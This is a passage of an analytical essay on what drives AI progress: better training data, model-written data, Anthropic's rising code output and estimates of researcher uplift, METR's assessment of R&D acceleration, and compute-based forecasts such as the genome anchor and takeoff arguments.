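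*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned such comparisons into a contest in which entrants select data from a pool of 240 trillion tokens and the organisers fix the training code. To make their own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, the organisers filtered pages with rules, removed duplicates, and used a simple classifier to keep the top tenth of pages. A model with 7 billion weights, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge where guessing scores 25%. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times the compute. The comparison isn't controlled, because Meta used its own training code, and Li and colleagues say their models are weaker at programming and mathematics.

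Two later projects measured their datasets against DCLM-Baseline. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) combined three classifiers that score quality differently and added questions and answers that a model wrote from good pages. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a project with Apple researchers, ranked pages by their similarity to benchmark training questions.

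| Source | Models and training | Data selected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penedo and colleagues | 1.71 billion weights, 350 billion tokens | Educational pages | MMLU 33% to 37%, against FineWeb |
| Li and colleagues | 7 billion weights, 280 billion tokens | Top tenth by classifier | MMLU 37.3% to 50.8%, against FineWeb-Edu |
| Su and colleagues | 8 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | Best pages plus model-written questions | MMLU 53.4% to 59.0%, against DCLM-Baseline |
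| *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* | Over 500 models, $10^{19}$ to $10^{22}$ operations | Pages similar to benchmark questions | Same score for 2.1 times less compute than DCLM-Baseline, 4.7 times less than unselected data |

Selecting pages that resemble the test comes close to teaching to the test. In the Apple project, this improved the targeted skills at the expense of broader ones. But when the researchers instead targeted 39 unrelated benchmarks, their models still matched or beat models trained on ordinary datasets on the original ten benchmarks. Part of the gain therefore carries over to untargeted tasks.

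Progress has continued, though in smaller steps. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports an average score of 48.07% after 200 billion tokens, 1.82 percentage points above DCLM-Baseline.

### The case against data

The best argument against Millidge is that small experiments overstate the value of better data. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, whereas the advantage of filtering seems to shrink. In the Apple project, the best choice was to keep only the top 3% of the text at $10^{20}$ operations, but 30% at $10^{23}$. Gundlach and colleagues also put the gain from better datasets far below the gain from the transformer, although they ran no data experiments and noted that newer collections such as UltraFineWeb could have a larger effect.

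Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested an extreme case of this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of different sizes on each, repeating the text as often as it helped. Small models did better on filtered text. Models with at least 330 million weights eventually did best on the raw text, because the filters also removed useful information. Large models could even learn from extra pages whose words had been randomly shuffled.

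The crossover takes more compute when there is more raw text. Mohri and colleagues predict that for the full pool of 240 trillion tokens it would come at around $10^{30}$ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than $10^{26}$, a ten-thousandth of that, so filtering should keep helping for some time. Their result isn't evidence against adding new text, such as experts' answers, and if anything it implies that extra text is more valuable.

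Patel and Han add that their measure undervalues work on models, because much of that work makes very large training runs possible. For example, a technique that keeps a run of $10^{25}$ operations from failing saves no compute in a run of $10^{19}$.

Millidge and Gundlach also describe different periods. The transformer, the largest item in Gundlach's total, dates from 2017, and Millidge was writing about the years after 2022. Anson Ho, the lead researcher on both the 22,000-fold and the sixfold estimates, accepts parts of both accounts in Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*. He thinks data supplied the bulk of the recent gains, but isn't sure the numbers add up. Byrnes gives data a slightly smaller share in his rough breakdown for a small model. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 with Karpathy's nanochat in 2026, a 600-fold fall. Byrnes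 guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6-fold, better learning algorithms 5-fold, tuning for particular chips 2.5-fold and better data 8-fold. Leaving out hardware, data would account for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

Better data probably explains about half or more of the gains that small models have made on benchmarks since 2019, but I don't think this evidence supports a single percentage for all models.

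### Text written by models

Developers increasingly train on text that another model wrote. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. At the larger data budgets, training reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when a third of the text was web pages that a model had rewritten more clearly or as questions and answers. Training only on rewritten pages was no faster than training on ordinary ones, and training only on model-written textbooks was worse. Larger models didn't necessarily write better training text than one with about 8 billion weights. The ordinary pages in these tests were unfiltered, so a good filter may have given part of the same speedup.

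Writing the text takes compute that estimates of algorithmic progress usually leave out. Su and colleagues used a model with 12 billion weights to produce about 1.9 trillion tokens, and it had to read roughly 2.7 trillion tokens of source text along the way. At two operations per weight for each token, that comes to

$$2 \times 12 \times 10^9 \times 4.6 \times 10^{12} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{23}$$

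or about 15% of the compute for training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. Many models can share the dataset, which spreads the cost.

The omission matters more for distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took only 3% of the compute to train. That is about a 33-fold gain in efficiency if you count only the student, but training both models took 103% of the teacher's compute, so the first student saved no training compute overall.

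### Practice tasks

The practice tasks for reinforcement learning are data too, and some are elaborate. Millidge mentions working, pixel-perfect copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon.

The tasks must also be the right difficulty for the model. If a model succeeds once in a thousand tries, a batch of 16 attempts contains a success less than 2% of the time, so there is usually nothing to reward. If it succeeds once in ten tries, the chance is 81%. Millidge thinks reinforcement learning began to work partly because pre-training had made models good enough to earn some reward, and he counts this as partly a data breakthrough.

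Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks. The effect of this data is harder to measure than its cost. For instance, the estimated tenfold gain from reasoning models combines the effects of the tasks and the learning method. As a commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out, the tasks would have been useless before somebody invented the method.

### Whether data work is code

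Filters, text generators and practice tasks are all software, so there is a good case for counting them in the code base. Practice tasks could make up most of it. A laboratory with 10,000 simulated workplaces of 2,000 lines each would have 20 million lines, about 18 times as many as OpenAI's Codex harness. The length of this kind of code also predicts the labour of writing it fairly well, because a programmer who copies a booking website knows what to write.

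But the number of lines is a poor measure of the data's value. Li and colleagues trained their classifier on different examples of good text without changing its code. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the resulting language model scored 35.7 when the examples were Wikipedia articles and 41.0 when they were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Similarly, Su and colleagues needed only five kinds of prompt to produce 1.9 trillion tokens.

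Finding the right filter costs far more than writing it. Penedo and colleagues began with over 50 measurements of web pages, turned them into 16 candidate rules and kept three. Their experiments took about 80,000 chip-hours, which would cost $240,000 at the $3 an hour Karpathy assumes for nanochat. Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments and found that people's judgements of quality were of limited use in choosing text. A short filter can therefore contain knowledge that was expensive to acquire, as can a short training program. Laboratories can also get valuable data without any new code, for example when a doctor writes a worked answer.

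Whether all this counts as data or algorithms depends partly on definitions. The same commenter would count model-written text as algorithmic progress, because a better algorithm produced it, and gives AlphaGo Zero's games against itself as an example. The more useful question for a forecaster is what must grow for progress to continue. Filtering draws on a limited stock of web pages, self-play needs mainly compute, and expert answers need more experts.

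### What outsiders can't separate

Penedo and colleagues describe methods of selecting training data as "closely guarded trade secrets". Even companies that publish a model's weights often keep its dataset private, and few disclose how much compute they use after pre-training. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that losses on different datasets are hard to compare, so loss isn't a good measure of how much better data contributes.

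DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher shows how hard it is for outsiders to separate the effect of better data from that of other improvements. Another commenter on Byrnes's post reported that Gopher reached the same score as two public model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter found no published algorithm that obviously explained the difference. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books, but that undisclosed methods or better settings could also be the reason.

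A laboratory could estimate data's share of the progress more precisely by using its 2023 recipe to train a model on its 2026 data, and its 2026 recipe to train one on its 2023 data, at $10^{25}$ operations or more. If the gains from data and recipe overlapped as much as they did for Patel and Han, the experiment would still give a range rather than a single number.

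## Whether writing more code speeds up AI progress

AI tools have made code much easier to write, and Anthropic now publishes figures on how much each engineer produces. People often cite these figures as a sign that AI research is speeding up. The length of a code base is a poor guide to how hard a system is to build, but how quickly people add to it might still show how fast their research is progressing. That depends mostly on what the new code does and how much of a researcher's job was coding before these tools.

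### Anthropic's figures

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Merging means adding code to the shared code base, so the figure excludes drafts and throwaway scripts. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, puts output per engineer at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

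Anthropic's essay isn't quite consistent about the baseline, because its introduction compares the present with 2021–2025 rather than 2024. Its figure for the "typical" engineer is an average, the total code divided by the number of people who have written any in the past twelve months. A few people who each run many agents can raise this average a lot.

Anthropic itself cautions that line counts measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes the most obvious motive for padding code.

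### The share that AI writes

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The company's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but that figure also includes scripts and experimental code.

AI can write a large share of an engineer's code while speeding up her work only slightly. Suppose she writes 100 lines a day by hand and starts having an agent write another 900 lines a day of small tools for viewing results. AI now writes 90% of her code, but if the tools save her half an hour in an eight-hour day, she gets only about 7% more done.

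If code per engineer rose eightfold and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times as much as an engineer wrote in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct and review Claude's work are surely not typing more than before, so more than a third of that remainder can't be handwritten. Anthropic says that its method of tracing lines to Claude has gaps, and that the untraced lines include automatically generated code. Claude's true share is therefore probably higher than the company reports, and some of the growth may be generated files that required no thought.

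The share of code written by AI has been exaggerated before. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it was true on many teams but not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined the claim using his statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. It concluded that a minority of teams had reached 90% and that the average for merged code was more like 50%. The share would be closer to 90% if it included every script that was at all useful, even those that ran only once.

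Redwood Research also guessed that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code with very little value. One reader objected that engineers answer for the quality of the code they merge, so if AI wrote 90% of it, they should be at least four times as productive. The objection works for code the engineers would have written anyway, but code can pass review and run correctly while doing something hardly anyone needs.

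### From code to researcher uplift

In July 2026 Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies for researcher uplift. He defines an uplift of $X$ to mean that AI is as useful as having every researcher work $X$ times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. He starts with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

$$Y = q_n^{\,\beta}\; q_o^{\,1-\beta}$$

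Here $Y$ is the value of the research, $q_n$ is the quantity of code, $q_o$ is the quantity of all other work, and $\beta$ is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes that AI gives no help with the other work, so $q_o$ stays the same. If the quantity of code grows by a factor $M$, dividing the new value by the old one gives an uplift of

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

He sets $\beta$ at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. An eightfold rise in code then gives a factor of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.83.

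The result depends heavily on $\beta$. The uplift is only 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa says he is very unsure of $\beta$ and keeps it at 0.5 for simplicity.

### How far code can replace other work

The Cobb–Douglas formula assumes a fixed value for how easily code can replace other research work. To test this assumption, Kwa used a more general formula in which this value, the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$, can vary. When $\sigma$ is near zero, more of either is useless without more of the other. When $\sigma$ is large, either can easily replace the other. The Cobb–Douglas formula is the case where $\sigma = 1$.

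For each value of $\sigma$, Kwa worked out how much faster coding must have become for researchers who divide their time sensibly to end up writing eight times as much:

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Increase in code per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |
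| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how easily code can replace other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code can't replace other work, researchers who code faster will spend less time coding and more on whatever is holding them up. They could then write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If code replaces other work easily, they will spend most of the day coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough to explain the same output.

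With a strict bottleneck ($\sigma = 0$), code output could at most double, however fast coding became. Kwa therefore treats the eightfold rise as evidence against one. He also thinks a $\sigma$ of 0.3 is too low, because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding.

The cancellation is partly a coincidence. For values of $\sigma$ near 1, Kwa shows that

$$\Delta \ln U \approx \beta(1-\beta)\left[\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2} - \ln M\right](\sigma-1)$$

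The term in square brackets is zero when $\ln M = 2$, or $M = e^2 \approx 7.4$. Anthropic's figure of eight happens to be close to this value.

### Verbose and barely useful code

The reasoning so far assumes that a line written in 2026 is equal to a line written in 2024. Kwa first relaxed this assumption by separating low-stakes code from high-stakes code, which AI probably speeds up less. He supposed that the speedup for high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two kinds, an eightfold rise in total lines means that low-stakes code became 22.6 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times. The uplift is then 2.49, and it ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the splits he finds plausible.

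AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten programmers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa uses 1.83 as a shaky central value. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, for which the simple formula gives an uplift of 2.1.

Wordier code can't easily explain the whole rise, though. AI already wrote most of the code by the end of 2025, and output per engineer has more than tripled since. To Kwa, the newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced. But he warns that researchers may stop reading code once AI produces enough of it, and then nobody will notice if it becomes bloated.

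Some code is concise but still has little value. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for one check. Nobody would have done these by hand. His colleague Nate Rush thinks such cases matter more than Kwa allows. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. That gives an uplift of only 1.6 by Kwa's formula.

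Rush's objection also weakens the argument about bottlenecks. Kwa infers that extra code must be valuable because researchers choose to write so much of it. But people may also write it because it is fun or because their employer encourages them to use AI. If so, the amount of code could rise eightfold despite a strict bottleneck elsewhere. Anthropic's engineers also write commercial software such as Claude Code, which can be an excellent use of their time without making research any faster.

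This work is hard to value. In an example from Anthropic's essay, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But no company would have paid someone to spend four years on it, so the benefit to Anthropic was presumably worth less than four years of an engineer's time.

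Other evidence suggests that the uplift could be higher. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that real training runs have less room for improvement. Still, a short piece of code that makes training more efficient is worth much more than its length suggests.

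AI may also help with the work that Kwa left out. If it made the rest of research 1.3 times as fast, his estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions where a researcher had gone off course, then asked Claude to suggest the next step. A separate Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. When the researcher's choice was good, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time, so they help mostly when the researcher has chosen badly.

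Kwa's own central estimate, after weighing all this, is an uplift of about 2.5.

### From researchers to research

A laboratory whose researchers become 2.83 times as productive doesn't make progress 2.83 times as fast, because it also needs chips to run its experiments. Kwa allows for this with Ryan Greenblatt's formula, whose exponents are 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. If the amount of compute stays the same, the pace of research rises by a factor of

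$$2.83^{0.55} \approx 1.77$$

Together, the two steps imply that the pace of progress rises as $M^{0.275}$, so it depends very weakly on the amount of code. To double the pace, engineers would have to write about twelve times as much code as before, all of it as useful as the old code. By the same formula, tripling the laboratory's research compute would speed up progress 1.6-fold, about as much as writing six times as much code.

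The lower figure fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Anthropic's engineers can now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and the company says human review has become a new bottleneck.

### Larger increases in code

Kwa's result is stable only because eight is close to 7.4. Suppose that code per engineer reached 45 times its 2024 level. The simple formula would give an uplift of $45^{0.5}$, or about 6.7, and research as a whole would run $6.7^{0.55}$, or about 2.8, times as fast as without AI. These numbers would be much less trustworthy than the ones for the second quarter of 2026, because the two effects would no longer cancel. Solving Kwa's equations again for a 45-fold rise gives:

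| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Increase in code per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550-fold | 4% | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 45-fold | 50% | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 23-fold | 96% | 12.2 | 4.0 |

For an eightfold rise, the same range of $\sigma$ changed the uplift only from 2.75 to 2.91. Kwa could therefore ignore how easily code replaces other work, but someone who applies the model to a much larger increase has to know it.

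The lines would also be harder to treat as comparable. With a 45-fold increase, an engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would merge 4,500. Reading them at ten lines a minute would take seven and a half hours, so either other people and AI tools would review most of them or nobody would. If the average line were worth only a sixth of what it was worth in the second quarter of 2026, the increase from eightfold to 45-fold would have added no value.

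### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring the results of research is a better way to find out whether it is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with unusually good access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data.

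METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the one used for Kaplan's scores for OpenAI's models. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included models that Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the latest of these raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

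Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which benchmarks measure best.

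METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's view that most of the acceleration by October 2026 "is due to AI", and Bot Mutiny gives METR's rough guess as 80%. Human researchers were still in charge and used AI mainly as an assistant. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Engineers were then merging only 2.5 times as much code as in 2024, so capabilities started to improve faster before most of the growth in code.

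How well does METR's result agree with Kwa's model? His formulas give these results for the three quarters up to June 2026:

| Quarter | Code per engineer (2024 = 1) | Researcher uplift | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The average pace over the three quarters is about 1.6, near the bottom of METR's interval. If coding used to take up 30% of researchers' time, the average would be 1.3, below the interval, and at 70% it would be 1.9, METR's central estimate. METR's period also includes the summer of 2026, so if code output kept rising, the model's average for the whole year would be somewhat higher.

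The two figures also measure different things. Kwa's measures the speed of software progress, while METR's measures growth in capability, which comes partly from bigger training runs. In the rough breakdown based on Ho and colleagues' data, compute added 0.25 units of capability a year and algorithms added 0.30. If the total yearly gain rose 1.9-fold while compute still added 0.25 units, algorithms would now add 0.80, or 2.7 times as much as before. The breakdown covers leading models in general, not just Anthropic's, but it suggests that Anthropic's research has sped up more than 1.9-fold and more than the formula predicts from the amount of code.

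### What the public can check

Outsiders have to take much of METR's assessment on trust, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he said revealing what drives the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

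In its public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR used the private data to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

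Employees' own estimates are higher than any of these. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By the time of METR's assessment, employees using the best internal model estimated around twelve times on average. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests testing such claims by asking whether the company would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but got four hours of work done in every hour. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the company would be.

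Part of the gap comes from confusing speed with value. In a METR (2026) survey of AI users, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People can also misjudge their speed. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

### Evidence from other software work

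METR tried to repeat that trial with later tools, using 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time the problem was that some programmers now like working with AI so much that they avoid tasks they might have to do without it. For the new recruits, METR (2026) measured an effect close to zero, with an interval that included both a modest speedup and a modest slowdown. METR believes that AI was probably speeding programmers up by late 2025, and that the people and tasks missing from the experiment may have gained the most.

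To look for a speedup, Epoch AI used its AI-judged estimates of how long work in the Codex repository would take an engineer without AI, and added up the estimates for what each of 41 core contributors merged in a day. In the second quarter of 2026, the total was at least 24 hours on 8.2% of the contributors' working days, compared with 2.0% a year earlier. The 2.0% is based on only two days out of 101. In the last two quarters of 2025, which had four to six times as many days, the share was about 1%, so the real rise may be more than fourfold.

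Still, Epoch AI regards its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something simpler. The judges' estimates also differed, and for the median change the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest.

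## What code size tells a forecaster

Code size would help a forecaster predict when advanced AI will arrive if writing the program were the main delay. It would help predict how suddenly it will arrive if a short program were likely to appear all at once. The best-known forecast to use anything like code size instead converted the length of the human genome into an amount of compute.

### The genome anchor

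In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, to estimate how much compute it would take to train "transformative" AI. By this she meant AI that could raise world economic growth from around 3% a year to around 30%.

One of them starts from the argument that the inherited design of the brain fits in 750 megabytes. Evolution searched among compact genomes that grow large brains, not among the far more numerous possible brains, and Cotra supposed that researchers might manage something similar. She therefore gave the model one weight for each byte of the genome, or 750 million. She then made three assumptions to get from weights to compute:

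1. Each second of the model's experience takes about $10^{16}$ operations, ten times her estimate for a human brain.
2. Each training example lasts between 1 and 32 years of experience, and about 5 on average. The model has to acquire an ability that evolution selected for, such as learning new skills quickly, and natural selection needs about a generation to test a genome.
3. The number of examples grows with the number of weights raised to a power of about 0.8, as experiments with existing networks suggested.

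Her median was $3 \times 10^{33}$ operations, about ten billion times the compute used for GPT-3. With examples of average length ($1.7 \times 10^8$ seconds), that corresponds to roughly 1.8 billion examples, or a little over two per weight:

$$10^{16} \times (1.7 \times 10^{8}) \times (1.8 \times 10^{9}) \approx 3 \times 10^{33}$$

Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10% in her overall forecast:

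| Anchor | Median compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of seconds to minutes | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of minutes to days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of hours to years | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Computation in all of animal evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

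The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

She doubted that anyone could soon design a network with so few weights. It would have to use each weight more than ten million times a second, whereas ordinary networks do between 1 and 100 operations per weight at each step. She wrote that cutting the number of weights that far would be a substantial move back towards ordinary programming and would require researchers to know much more about how brains work. The mouse genome is about as long as ours, which gave her another reason for doubt. If genome length set the cost, about $2 million would have been enough in 2020 to train a model with a tenth of a mouse brain's capacity to learn new video games quickly. Researchers had tried to build models that learn this way, without much success. She found a looser reading more plausible, in which the genome's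 length only indicates how much long-term experience an ordinary network needs.

The exact length of the genome has little effect on the forecast date. If only 100 megabytes of it are informative, the model has 7.5 times fewer weights and needs about five times less compute. That brings the date forward by about 15 months if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year. The growth rate matters far more. Getting from GPT-3 to the genome anchor's median takes about 18 years at 3.6-fold a year, but less than ten at 10.7-fold.

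*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives roughly those figures for the expected and actual rates. Cotra's overall forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the later estimate was three times. She had acknowledged spending less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. When John Crox put updated growth rates into a later version of the model, it gave a date of about 2030.

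Alexander reports that the forecast barely changes if the only anchor kept is a brain-sized network trained on examples lasting hours to days. The forecast's failure is therefore little evidence about whether the genome was a good guide, but it does show that a forecaster can work hard to estimate the size of a mind and still misjudge how fast the inputs are growing.

### What forecasters extrapolate now

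Recent forecasts mostly extend trends in compute, in capability indices, or in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The computer scientist Boaz Barak made an early forecast of this kind in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022). He guessed that a generally useful system might need 10 to 100 trillion weights. A model 100 times as large also needs about 100 times as much data, so it costs about 10,000 times as much to train. At 2022 prices, he estimated that training would cost $50 billion for 10 trillion weights and $5 trillion for 100 trillion.

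Forecasters generally measure task length with METR's time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months. Compute was also growing exponentially, so it is unclear what would happen to the horizon if growth in compute slowed.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, answered it with a simple model. More training compute lengthens the horizon directly. More compute for experiments also lengthens it, by helping researchers find better algorithms. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, then

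$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \varepsilon\,(1 + r)\,g_{\text{compute}}$$

where each $g$ is a growth rate, $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% with unchanged methods, and $r$ is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research input rises 1%. With their values of about 0.45 for $\varepsilon$ and 0.95 for $r$, the horizon grows almost as fast as compute. If compute growth halves, so does growth in the horizon.

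They applied this to OpenAI's reported spending plans, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

The evidence for the model is thin. Whitfill and colleagues checked $\varepsilon$ on two families of models, and the relation between compute and horizon was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale but flattened slightly at the top. If the flattening is real, the delays get longer, from two years to seven for week-long tasks. Their dates are also outdated. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry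 out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The proportional link between compute and progress is more useful than the dates, as long as AI researchers can't make up for missing chips.

Lines of code do appear in one well-known recent forecast. In *Timelines Forecast*, part of the *AI 2027* project, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when AI would be able to do all of a leading laboratory's coding, much faster and more cheaply than its engineers. As part of this, they estimated how long it would take to get from an AI that can change up to 10,000 lines in projects of up to 20,000 to one that can change more than 20,000 lines in projects of over 500,000. Both gave a median of 3 months at the 2024 rate of progress, and a group of professional forecasters gave 11. The two gave longer medians, 16 and 18 months, for the step to month-long tasks. Code size here describes the projects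 the AI works on, not the AI's own program.

### From a small core to a sudden takeoff

Issa Rice, who proposed measuring architecture and content in bits, also explained why the sizes might matter for takeoff. If 500 lines of Python were enough for an AI that could go on to improve itself, Rice thought a sudden takeoff would be more likely, because a short program has less room for many small improvements. If the smallest such program took gigabytes of source code, progress would come in smaller pieces. The first half of this inference has three steps:

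1. A small core means that few insights are missing.
2. Few insights mean large jumps in capability.
3. Large jumps mean a sudden takeoff.

The first step is partly right. A 500-line program can't contain thousands of separate ideas, so its length limits how many insights the finished program holds. But developing that program may take many more insights, including the discovery that some things aren't needed. The transformer's designers removed the recurrent part of earlier networks, and their code doesn't show the work it took to learn how to do without it. An insight can also add no lines of code. The Chinchilla results, for example, changed only how large developers made their models and how much text they trained them on.

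The size of each jump depends on how many insights are needed. Suppose that today's methods need to become a million times as efficient, and that ten equally valuable insights would achieve this. Each insight then multiplies efficiency by about four. If methods normally improve sixfold a year, that is about nine months' progress at once, which is noticeable but not a takeoff. With a hundred insights, each improves efficiency by about 15%, or less than a month's progress. A single enormous jump requires either one insight that provides nearly all of the improvement or a set of insights that are useless until the last is in place. Deep learning has mostly not worked that way. Attention was useful in translation networks before anyone built a transformer, and the transformer's own advantage grew gradually as developers gave it more compute.

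Reasoning models are the best recent test of the second step. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the scores of older models and checked how well each predicted the scores of newer ones. On three of its four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Scores jumped once when reasoning models arrived, then rose two to three times as fast. So a few changes in method can produce a visible jump. But those three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. The fourth, in which models get only five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

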